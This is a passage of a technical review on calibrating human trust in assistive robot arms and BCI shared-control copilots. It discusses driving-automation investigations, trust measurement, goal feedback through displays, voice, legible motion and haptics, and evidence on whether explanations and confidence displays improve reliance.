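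The reply is right about the valve. The BCI equivalent would be testing how a user copes when a cup slips out of the robot's hand, which is little guide to what happens when the copilot picks the wrong cup. But the reply doesn't remove the original weakness. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the 2014 analysis had hardly any evidence from professionals doing realistic work, and they regard it as an open question whether the effect applies in real workplaces. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that researchers established such effects in people trained for a limited task, so they may not carry over to untrained users of general-purpose systems. Someone with an assistive arm at home falls between the two groups, with some training but a far less predictable set of tasks.

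A backup can fail along with the system it supports. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants in an air traffic control simulation had advanced automation, plus highlighting of possible conflicts between aircraft that could help them when the advanced system failed. When the highlighting failed too, they were worse at noticing the advanced system's failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to show them where to look. A screen that highlights a copilot's inferred goal has the same weakness if it depends on the same camera as the copilot. When the camera misses a cup, the user doesn't get the right movement, and nothing on the screen shows that the cup was missed.

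### Partly automated driving

Partly automated cars steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, so they are a test of these ideas with people who have little training and are often distracted. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It found that Autopilot could operate in a wide range of conditions but did too little to keep drivers attentive, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

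That looks like overtrust, and NHTSA wrote of foreseeable misuse, but the crash records can't establish what the drivers believed. A driver may know that the car can miss a stationary lorry and still look away after an uneventful hour. The records also leave out every driver who noticed a hazard and braked in time, so they don't show how common the problem was.

Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger driver warnings. When NHTSA closed the first investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software kept crashing. More alerts may make a driver look up without changing what the driver thinks the car can do.

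Later investigations have focused more on the reliability of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which still requires a driver's supervision. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua report from October 2025, describes an NHTSA inquiry into 2.88 million cars. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing into oncoming lanes. The reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A year earlier, the agency had opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility.

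In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The car was reportedly using a driver-assistance system (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026), and NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving such systems since 2016. In October the agency was also reviewing a petition about a fleet of roughly 1,000 robotaxis (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026). A passenger in a robotaxi doesn't supervise the driving, so the petition concerns the machine's reliability rather than how well anyone monitors it.

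These totals don't give a failure rate because they omit how far the cars drove without incident and how often drivers corrected them. The news would therefore give owners little help in calibrating their trust. They would need to know how often the car fails in specific conditions, such as at junctions or in low sun, just as the robot arm's user needed specific information about cluttered tables.

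Unlike many BCI users, drivers can take over with controls that work independently of the automation, though they may have only a few seconds to do so.

### Measuring whether trust is calibrated

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire, which is a quick way to ask people about the attitude itself. But a rating of 80 out of 100 doesn't mean that the person expects the machine to be right 80 per cent of the time, so researchers can't subtract reliability from it. A question such as "How many of the next 20 grasps will pick up the right object?" puts trust and reliability on the same scale. To measure resolution, researchers also need to ask it separately for clear and cluttered tables.

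Averages across people can hide large errors too. Suppose a robot succeeds 77.5 per cent of the time, and one user expects 97.5 per cent while another expects 57.5 per cent. Their average expectation is right, though each is off by 20 points. Researchers who want to show better calibration have to report how far each person's expectation was from the actual success rate.

Takeovers are evidence of how people act on their trust. Well-calibrated users should take over often in conditions where the machine does worse than they do and seldom where it does better, so it is useful to compare takeovers between the two. Judging each takeover by its result would be misleading, because a user who takes over at a clear table may happen to prevent one of the robot's rare errors there but would still do better in the long run by leaving it alone. For users who have no workable way to take over, researchers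 could offer an easy way to pause the arm and count how often they use it.

Eye tracking shows how closely people monitor the machine. In driving studies, researchers record how often and for how long the driver looks away from the road. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away under partial automation and others did not, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*. Gaze is harder to interpret in a BCI that also uses it for control, because a user who looks at a cup may be selecting it or checking that the arm is going to the right place, and the eye tracker records the same thing in both cases.

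Studies differ in their terms as well as their methods. Mehrotra (2024), a systematic review, covers work on appropriate, warranted and justified trust, and on appropriate reliance. If two studies both report producing the right amount of trust, one may have measured an attitude and the other behaviour.

When developers report that a new feature made users trust a device more, that is good news only if users trusted it too little before. Suppose a robot succeeds 77.5 per cent of the time, and smoother movement raises the success rate a user expects from 70 to 85 per cent without changing how often the robot picks the right object. The user's expectation goes from 7.5 points too low to 7.5 points too high. A user who succeeds 80 per cent of the time alone would also switch from never using the robot to always using it, lowering their overall success from 80 to 77.5 per cent. A feature that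 improved calibration would make users trust the robot more on clear tables and less on cluttered ones, and might not change the average trust rating.

A test also has to include enough failures for users to learn from. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of completing ten attempts without an error, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time still has an 11 per cent chance. After a short demonstration without errors, a user can't tell which machine they have, and a high trust score at that point mostly reflects the first impression the developers arranged.

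## Which signals show users what the device thinks they want?

A box drawn around one object on a screen can show a user which goal the software has inferred. In a recent comparison of several signals, the box also helped the software infer the goal correctly more often, because people who could see a mistake changed how they steered. Speech, touch and the robot's own movement can convey the same information. But nearly all the participants in these experiments steered by hand, and researchers have hardly tested what users do when the software infers the wrong goal with high confidence.

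### Screens and headphones

Earlier studies mostly tested one kind of feedback as part of a particular robot system, so the effect of the feedback was hard to separate from that of the system. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, changed only the feedback. Twenty-five people from a university campus steered a robot arm with an Xbox controller while software inferred their goal and blended its own commands with theirs.

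Participants received feedback through a tablet or headphones, in a sparse or a rich form. The sparse display put a box around the most likely object. The rich display put a box around every object, coloured from red to green by confidence, with a label and a number. The sparse audio named the most likely object whenever it changed, and the rich audio added percentages, such as 60 per cent for the bottle and 40 per cent for the cup. Participants also worked with help but no feedback, and with the joystick alone.

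Every participant did two tasks in all six conditions. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, there were six objects on a cluttered table, and they had to put a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can, in that order, into the right recycling bins.

In both tasks, all four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the software had inferred the right goal and reduced the number of times the inferred goal changed during a trial. The four did not differ significantly from one another on either measure. The inference software never changed, so the improvement must have come from the participants' steering. For example, someone who sees a box around the wrong bottle can push the joystick more firmly towards the right one.

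Belsare and colleagues count how often the inferred goal changed to measure how often people had to correct the robot. The measure is indirect, because software that picked the wrong object and never switched would get a perfect score of zero. That can't be the main explanation for their result, since the software also inferred the correct goal for more of the time.

The results for trust were weaker. In the sorting task, the sparse display raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, the only significant increase in either task after correction for multiple comparisons. In the shelving task, average trust rose from 4.40 to 5.28 with the same display. The two increases are almost the same size, so the study is poor evidence that a sparse display builds trust only when the table is cluttered. The study also can't show whether trust became better calibrated, because nobody compared participants'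 trust when the software was right with their trust when it was wrong. Some extra trust was reasonable, since the software was right more often with feedback.

Preferences changed much more between the tasks:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse voice | 12% | 16% |
| Rich voice | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse display | 24% | 48% |
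| Rich display | 52% | 16% |

Support for the rich display fell from 13 people to four as the table became more cluttered. One participant liked seeing the confidence figures while shelving, but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." The extra detail did not improve coordination in either task, so people who ignored it probably lost little.

Hardly anyone wanted the rich voice. One participant called it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". People can choose when to look at a screen, but they heard the voice whenever the inferred goal changed. A few participants liked the sparse voice because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

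The rich voice may also have given users the least information when the software's confidence was lowest. To limit chatter, it mentioned only objects with a confidence above 40 per cent. If the figures add up to 100, at most two objects can pass that threshold, and none will when confidence is spread evenly across three or more.

### Showing the path as well as the goal

An earlier experiment found much less benefit from showing the goal alone. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, had 27 people use a PlayStation controller to grasp objects with a robot arm. All wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the wearer's view. One group saw nothing about the software's plans. Another saw a sphere round an object once the software estimated a more than 50 per cent chance that it was the target. The third group saw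 the sphere and ghostly images of the gripper at points along its intended path.

| Measure | No preview | Goal | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the movement with no user input | 32.7% | 38.8% | 58.2% |
| Predictability rating (1 to 5) | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 63.1 | 64.7 | 77.0 |

Only the preview of goal and path differed significantly from no preview, and only on the first two measures. Usability scores rose too, but the groups were small and the scores varied a lot.

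A user may still have a reason to keep steering when the sphere is around the right object. The arm sometimes has to move away from an object first, for example because a joint has reached its limit. The sphere alone doesn't show whether this detour is part of the plan, but a display of the arm's planned path does.

This result may be consistent with the finding that a simple box was enough. Belsare and colleagues measured whether the software had the right goal, while Brooks and Szafir measured whether people were willing to let the software take over. Knowing the software's goal may be enough for users to correct its inference, but not for them to hand over the movement. The comparison between the groups was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the sphere.

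Letting go seems to have been sensible in that experiment, since only one participant used up the four attempts allowed for an object. The preview could be harmful if it made people just as willing to let go when the software guessed the wrong object, which the study did not examine separately.

Showing drivers more information made things worse, if anything, in an experiment with a robotic wheelchair. In *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris (2018) had 16 able-bodied people drive four times through a course of doorways, corridors and obstacles. The chair followed the joystick unless it predicted a collision, in which case it substituted a safer command close to the driver's. All the drivers wore a headset, but only one group saw graphics in it.

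Drivers given graphics took longer in every round, even the fourth, when the researchers switched the graphics off. They may have been slower drivers to begin with, or the graphics may have held back their learning. The headset's field of view was only about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 degrees high, and drivers often missed the graphics on the floor, which showed the chair's predicted path and marked obstacles that might make the software step in. The path and the obstacle markers each got an average rating of 2.4 out of 5.

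Users rated a rear-view display highest among the graphics, at 4.1 out of 5. It helped them reverse without turning their heads so much, which could matter a great deal to someone with limited neck movement. But it showed the room behind the chair rather than what the software had decided, so it didn't make the machine any more transparent.

A pair of floating arrows revealed more about the software than any other graphic. The green arrow showed the driver's joystick command, and the red one showed the command the chair carried out. Many drivers misunderstood the arrows and wondered whether they were supposed to make the green one match the red one.

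With some training, BCI users might be able to trace errors using a similar pair of arrows, one showing the decoded command and the other showing the final, blended command. If the user meant to go left but the first arrow pointed right, the error occurred before the copilot acted. If the first arrow pointed left and the second pointed right, the copilot changed the command. The arrows could not distinguish a poor brain signal from an error in decoding a good one, but they would keep users from blaming their own concentration for changes the copilot made.

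In a later wheelchair study, *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, Zolotas and Demiris (2020) added eye tracking to the headset. They report that the graphics helped people recover faster when the chair behaved unexpectedly. For an assistive device, recovery time may be a better test than lap time, since transparency is most useful when something has gone wrong.

### Movement that gives away the goal

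A robot can also show its goal by how it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of movement that can conflict. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, which is usually the direct path. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. If a tissue is just to the right of a cup, the straight path to the tissue is predictable, but a path that first swings out to the right is more legible.

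Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, give a formula for scoring a path. For a movement sampled at regular moments, it amounts to:

legibility = Σ f(t)P(t) / Σ f(t)

P(t) is the probability that an observer who expects the robot to move efficiently would assign to the true goal after watching up to time t. The weight f(t) is the time remaining, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early.

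Suppose a movement lasts four seconds, and the probability an observer assigns to the correct goal is sampled at the start of each second. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.9 on the direct path, and 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on the curved path. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the direct path averages 0.585 and the curved path 0.715, even though both make the goal obvious by the end.

With two goals, swinging out further always raises this score, but at some point a real observer stops thinking that the robot is reaching for the tissue and starts thinking that it is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far the path could depart from the expected one, and tested different limits online. They asked people to stop a slow video as soon as they felt sure of the goal, and analysed 297 responses.

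Moderately exaggerating the robot's path helped people identify its goal sooner, but exaggerating it further did not help more. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. They were more confident, and more often right, with the moderate curve than with either the direct path or the most extreme curve. People who saw extreme curves were more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

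Legible movement also seems to help when people work alongside a robot. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that legible movement made teamwork more fluent than predictable movement did, and that movement planned only to complete the task could harm coordination.

### Legible movement in shared control

In those experiments, the robot had its own goal and the person did not steer it. In shared control, the robot's movement has to reveal what the software takes the user's goal to be. The software can't plan the whole path beforehand either, because the user may steer somewhere else at any moment. Liu and colleagues therefore score one small movement at a time:

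L = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | nearest rival)

P(movement | goal) is the probability that a user who wanted that goal would make that movement. The nearest rival is the other goal that makes the movement most likely. If L is close to zero, the movement fits the inferred goal and its nearest rival about equally well. The larger L is, the more clearly the movement indicates the inferred goal.

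The robot then picks the movement with the highest value of:

λL − D

D is the distance to the inferred goal after the movement, and λ sets how much legibility matters compared with progress. When λ is zero, the robot takes the direct path.

The numbers in this example of the tissue and the cup are invented. Moving straight ahead has a probability of 0.30 if the user wants the tissue and 0.28 if the user wants the cup, so L is 0.07. This move leaves the hand 50 centimetres from the tissue. Veering away from the cup has probabilities of 0.24 and 0.08, so L is 1.10, but it leaves the hand 50.2 centimetres from the tissue. The robot will veer if λ is above about 0.19. This threshold depends on the unit of distance, so a value of λ from one set-up is of little use in another.

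The method assumes that users will interpret the robot's movement as they would another person's steering. To test this, Liu and colleagues had 20 people use a game controller to steer a dot on a screen towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The system paused halfway through each trial, and participants said whether the robot had recognized their intention and which target it had inferred.

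With direct movement, participants named the inferred target correctly in 54 per cent of trials, about as well as guessing. They were right in 96 per cent of trials with medium legibility and 99 per cent with high legibility. They felt understood in 38 per cent of trials with direct movement, compared with 96 per cent with medium legibility and 99 per cent with high legibility. They also pushed the stick less with either legible version.

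These figures, though impressive, don't prove that people can tell which target the software has inferred. Participants knew which target they wanted, so whenever the software had inferred that target, they could have answered correctly just by assuming it was right. To test for this, the researchers would need to include trials in which the software had inferred the wrong target and check whether participants noticed.

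Participants found high legibility more intuitive than medium legibility, rating it 8.4 out of 10 compared with 6.7, but did not feel that they collaborated any better. Some thought it made the robot too assertive.

Another 15 people used a game controller to steer a real robot arm towards one of two small boxes, 8 centimetres apart. Compared with direct movement, legible movement reduced their average input by 27 per cent but increased the average task time by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Because the trials took longer, total input fell by less, roughly 18 per cent. Ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10.

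For someone who finds steering tiring, that is well worth an extra second or so. The bigger worry, which Liu and colleagues raise themselves, is that legible movement could make a wrong inference harder for the user to ignore when the software has a large share of control. They did not directly test cases in which the software was confident but wrong.

A clear movement towards the wrong object would reveal the mistake earlier, while the hand was still far from both objects. But it would also carry the hand away from the right object sooner and with more force, because the robot's share of control rises with its confidence. Whether this helps or harms the user probably depends on how quickly they can correct the arm. The experiments also had only two targets. With six objects on the table, moving the hand away from one alternative might bring it closer to another.

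### Forces and vibrations

Users can feel a touch signal while looking at something else. In *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation* (Zhang, Tron and Khurshid, 2021), 12 people flew a simulated drone on a search-and-rescue mission. When a pilot's command was unsafe, the software replaced it with the closest safe one. In one version, the controller also pushed on the pilot's hand with a force proportional to the difference between the two commands.

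The pilot felt nothing when the software left the command alone, and a stronger push the more the software changed it. The force gave much the same information as the wheelchair's two arrows, but the pilot didn't have to look at or interpret anything. Adding the force improved agreement between pilot and software, and the version with both the override and the force improved performance and satisfaction.

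*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a system that can convey the robot's intentions through either a force-feedback controller, which pushes back, or an ordinary joystick. Seven participants preferred the force feedback and five preferred the joystick, which they found simple and familiar from games.

A wristband can do a different job, which is to call the user back when the software needs help. Mullen and colleagues, in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, built one that squeezes the wrist and vibrates in patterns. For instance, vibrations at the top and bottom ask the user to steer the arm up or down. The band sends a prompt when this quantity passes a threshold:

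C = Σ b(g) × [value of the best movement for g − value of the robot's planned movement for g]

Here b(g) is the probability that the software assigns to goal g. The value of a movement for a goal is minus the squared distance that would remain to that goal, so C is large when the planned movement is poor for goals with high probability.

In an invented example, the software gives even odds to two shelf positions, one 10 centimetres above the hand's height and one 10 centimetres below, so it plans to move straight ahead. If the shelf is 60 centimetres away and the hand moves 1 centimetre at a time, C is about 1.7, because going straight ahead is nearly right for both positions. At 10 centimetres from the shelf, C is 8.3. The right move now depends on which position the user wants, so the wristband prompts the user.

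Ten people tested the system by guiding a robot arm while playing a game on a screen set at right angles to it, so they couldn't watch both. They tried four kinds of feedback: a display on the game's screen, an augmented-reality headset showing the likely paths, the wristband, and the headset and wristband together. Participants scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband, and they spent the least time steering when they had both devices.

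The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the ordinary screen, and several participants found it uncomfortable. Mullen and colleagues suggest that pairing the wristband with a well-placed screen, which they did not test, might work as well as pairing it with the headset.

In one of their tasks, a fault made the software lose what it had learned about the participant's goal halfway through, so it needed guidance again. The wristband suits that kind of failure, because the software becomes unsure, but it is much less suited to cases where the software is confident about the wrong goal. In the shelf example, suppose the user wants the lower position but the software gives the upper one a probability of 0.95. Even 10 centimetres from the shelf, C is only about 1.4, less than it was at 60 centimetres with even odds. A threshold above both values but below 8.3 would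 produce no prompt, and the user, busy with the game, would have no reason to look up.

A display of the inferred goal can reveal a mistake even when the software has high confidence in the wrong goal. If a box appears around the wrong cup, users can see the error because they know which cup they want, but only if they are looking. A brief touch signal whenever the inferred goal changes might alert users who aren't looking, and it would not depend on the software having low confidence.

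Simple haptic patterns may be enough to show users what a device thinks they want. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) use wristbands to send abstract signals about a robot's state instead of imitating what its hand would feel. They divide the signals into confirmations and exceptions. An assistive arm could use one pattern for a new goal and another for a goal it can't reach.

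### What would work with a BCI

Belsare et al. and Liu et al. both used hand controllers and did not test BCI users. This matters because feedback helps only if the user can act on it. A joystick user who sees a box around the wrong bottle can quickly correct the mistake, but a BCI user may notice it just as soon and have no quick way to correct it.

In the earlier example of the glass and the mug, the software needs six more correct inputs than wrong ones after the three misreadings to become as confident in the glass as it was in the mug. If six in every ten inputs are correct, that takes 30 inputs on average, or 15 seconds at two inputs a second. Someone whose joystick inputs were correct 95 per cent of the time would need about seven inputs with the same software.

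A box round the mug would not shorten those 15 seconds, and a display without a veto might mainly give users a better view of mistakes they can't prevent. The BCI user also needs a separate way to say "not that one", such as the jaw clench that participants used to cancel actions in the simulated kitchen. The software could then remove the mug from its list at once.

Looking at visual feedback may also count as a command, because many BCI systems already use gaze for control. With some gaze-controlled arms, users select an object by looking at it for a set time, called the dwell time. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) explores which dwell times would be workable. If the dwell time is one second and a box appears round the wrong cup, a user who looks at the cup for a second to check it confirms the selection by accident.

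Designers could reduce this risk by having the system ignore gaze briefly after the display changes, or by using a sound or touch signal instead. With the BCI that has flashing markers around the robot's hand, users have to look at a marker to move the arm, so a tablet beside the arm would be a poor choice. The BCI's headset could highlight the inferred object in the scene, but users would still have to look away from the markers to inspect it, and the extra eye movements could disturb the EEG.

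Legible movement needs no extra equipment, and the user is probably watching the arm anyway. But the arm's movement combines the user's command with the device's. In Liu and colleagues' controller, the user's command kept between 20 and 60 per cent of the weight whenever the user was steering. With an unsteady decoder, the user's part of the movement would include a lot of noise, and the device's deliberate swing away from the cup could easily look like another misreading.

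Part of the benefit also came from users letting go of the joystick so that the robot could take over. With a decoder that has no option for rest, like the one behind the five-key piano, users could understand that the robot had the right goal and still be unable to stop steering.

The sparse voice would suit many BCI users better than a tablet because it leaves their eyes free. They would probably want little more than a single word when the goal changes, because imagining a movement takes concentration, and the longer messages distracted even people using a joystick. Users should be able to switch the voice off, since it would be a nuisance during a conversation.

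Touch signals only work where the person can feel them. Force feedback through a hand controller doesn't help someone who doesn't use one, and some people with spinal cord injuries would not feel a wristband. A small vibrating motor on the shoulder or neck might work for them. If the decoder relies on imagined hand movements, designers would also need to check that the vibration does not disturb the brain activity the decoder reads, because the brain's touch and movement areas are next to each other.

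## Do explanations and confidence figures help people rely on a device at the right moments?

A box drawn around a mug can show that a robotic arm is about to reach for it, but not why the software chose the mug or how likely that choice is to be right. A confidence figure can help people decide when to rely on a machine, provided that the figure is accurate and changes with the situation. Explanations have been less helpful. They often make people trust a machine more, sometimes even when it is wrong, and on average they do little to improve people's decisions.

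### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what an operator might need to know about an automated agent into three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is its predicted outcome, with the chance of success and any uncertainty in the prediction.

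On an assistive arm, a level 1 display might show "reaching for the mug". Level 2 would add that the user's last three commands pointed towards the mug. Level 3 might give a 77 per cent chance that the mug is the right object and warn that a wet handle could slip. Belsare and colleagues tested a sparse display with only level 1 information and a rich display that added confidence figures.

An interface need not include every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. This is plausible, but it was still untested when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the research for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

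Chen and colleagues want people to accept a machine's proposals when it is right and override them when it is wrong. They do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because someone who learns that a machine is unreliable should trust it less. An experiment therefore has to count both correct acceptances and correct overrides.

### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

Mercado and colleagues (2016) counted both among people supervising unmanned vehicles. As Bhaskara describes the experiment, a software agent recommended Plan A for each mission, and the operator could accept it or choose Plan B. Operators could check the plans against intelligence messages they had received, some of which were relevant.

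The simplest screen showed only the plan. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in text and as coloured wedges of different sizes. The fullest also listed unknowns, such as how fog would affect speed. The table shows how often operators accepted wrong recommendations, converted from the rejection rates Bhaskara reports.

| What the screen showed | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong | Difference |
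|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 33% | 54 points |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 70 points |

The reasons helped operators both accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Naming the uncertainties hardly affected how often they accepted right plans, but it made them much better at rejecting wrong ones. So the extra information did not just make operators more trusting, since that would have led them to accept more of the wrong plans too.

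The benefit of showing uncertainty therefore depends on how often the machine errs. Suppose operators always behaved as they did in this experiment. With an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time, adding uncertainty to the reasons would raise the share of correct decisions by 6.8 percentage points:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 14 = 6.8

With an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time, the gain would be only 2.6 points, and the user might reasonably find the warnings a nuisance.

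Chen and colleagues had expected extra information to increase operators' workload, but the operators in Mercado's study reported no more workload and took no longer to decide when their screens showed more. The conditions were favourable, though, because everything the agent displayed in support of its plans was true, even when its recommendation was wrong.

In other experiments in Bhaskara's review, extra detail helped less. Wright and colleagues (2016) had people guide a convoy while an agent recommended changes of route. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the agent also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, that benefit disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had created ambiguity. Operators had to decide for themselves how much weight to give an hour-old report of fog.

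In Selkowitz and colleagues' (2016) experiment, people monitoring a robotic squad member understood its behaviour best when the display included predicted outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, as semi-opaque blocks, their understanding was no longer significantly better than with simpler displays. The difference from Mercado's results may be partly due to how the screens expressed uncertainty. People can see what is uncertain from a sentence saying that fog might affect speed, without having to interpret a semi-opaque block. But this is only a guess, because the tasks also differed.

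### Confidence that changes with the situation

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested confidence displays with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so acting on the wrong diagnosis may make a stall more likely.

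Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continuously updated measure of its confidence. The pilots who saw this measure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they more often reversed their first response when that response wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The equivalent for the robot arm, which did much better on clear tables than on cluttered ones, would be a confidence figure that dropped as someone put more cups on the table.

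When the confidence figure was low, the pilots could use their own judgement. A BCI user who has no better way to move the arm could at least wait for the signal to improve.

How much confidence is enough depends on what an error costs. Suppose that letting the robot take over saves the user G seconds if it has the right object and costs L seconds if it has the wrong one. If p is the probability that it has the right one, letting go saves time on average when:

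p > L / (G + L)

If a correct grasp saves 20 seconds and a wrong one wastes 60, relying on the device saves time on average only when the probability of a correct grasp is above 0.75. The displayed figure matters most when the true probability is close to that threshold, where a small error in the software's assumptions can put the figure on the wrong side.

In the earlier example of the glass and the mug, each decoded input was correct 60 per cent of the time. When two inputs agree, the probability that they indicate the right object is 0.69, so the user should keep steering. If the software calculated this probability using a mistaken accuracy of 80 per cent, it would display 0.94. A user who believed that figure would stop steering and lose about five seconds per attempt on average.

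Makers can check a confidence display by counting how often the software was right when the display showed about 90 per cent. If the display is accurate, the software will usually be right on 84 to 96 of 100 such occasions. But someone who makes 20 grasps a day, only some of them at that confidence level, would need weeks to produce 100, and their EEG might have changed by then.

Makers also have to choose the right number to display. In Downey and colleagues' arm, the machine's share of control depended only on nearness to the object, so it would badly mislead a user who took it for confidence. Even a true probability covers only the goals on the software's list.

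### Why explanations can raise trust too far

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which university students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

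The pilots' display could lower their reliance at one moment and raise it at the next, whereas the students' explanation was about the aid in general. The explanation probably made the aid's mistakes seem understandable without helping students spot the next one. This corrected an unfairly harsh judgement among students with a reliable aid, but did harm to those with an unreliable one.

The maker of an assistive arm could easily produce the same effect by stating in a leaflet that the arm sometimes confuses objects that are close together. This would reassure a user who had just received the wrong cup, but it would improve their decisions only if they then watched the arm more carefully whenever two cups stood side by side.

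*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examined whether explanations also helped people choose the right answer from a fixed set of options.

In Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles, people who had AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help. Compared with AI advice alone, the explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This means that an average person with explanations would do better than about 54 per cent of people who had only the advice, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no benefit.

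Even that estimate may overstate the benefit, which was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and a non-significant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI did not differ significantly from those that gave similar examples or described what would have changed its answer.

Haag measured only how often people were right, and a small average gain can hide a loss. Suppose advice is right 75 per cent of the time, and explanations lead people to follow right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 10 points more often. Their accuracy still rises slightly:

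0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 10 = 1.25

They would make slightly more correct decisions overall but catch fewer of the machine's mistakes. Catching a mistake may matter more than overall accuracy to someone whose arm is about to tip over a full cup.

Reviews of medical AI report more favourable results, but explanations may not account for all of the benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments, and that 23 of 34 studies found better diagnostic performance. Some of those studies tested the advice and the explanation together. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included explanations, though the advice alone might have produced most of that gain.

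*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, clinicians who were given explanations were better at both agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Explanations can therefore do what Chen and colleagues hoped. But three of the 11 studies also reported problems with clinicians' reliance, such as overreliance, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

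### Robots that explain themselves in words

A robot that uses a language model can explain its reasons aloud in fluent sentences, but research on AI advice suggests caution. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which AI recommendations improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a narrative explanation did not improve their decisions further, but evaluators followed the recommendations more often and challenged them less when they were wrong.

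*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a similar problem in neuroradiology, where people took GPT-4's detailed, fluent explanations as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when its recommendations were wrong. The paper argues against relying on explanations to calibrate trust, so its examples may have been selected to support that view, but they agree with Dzindolet and colleagues' much older result.

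Copilot users have an advantage over these evaluators and clinicians because they know which cup they want, whereas a doctor reading a scan doesn't know the right answer. An explanation is unlikely to change the user's mind about the cup. Fluent speech is riskier when users can't check what they're told, such as whether the grip is secure or what caused the last mistake. For example, a user who already doubts their own concentration will probably believe a spoken message that their signal was unclear.

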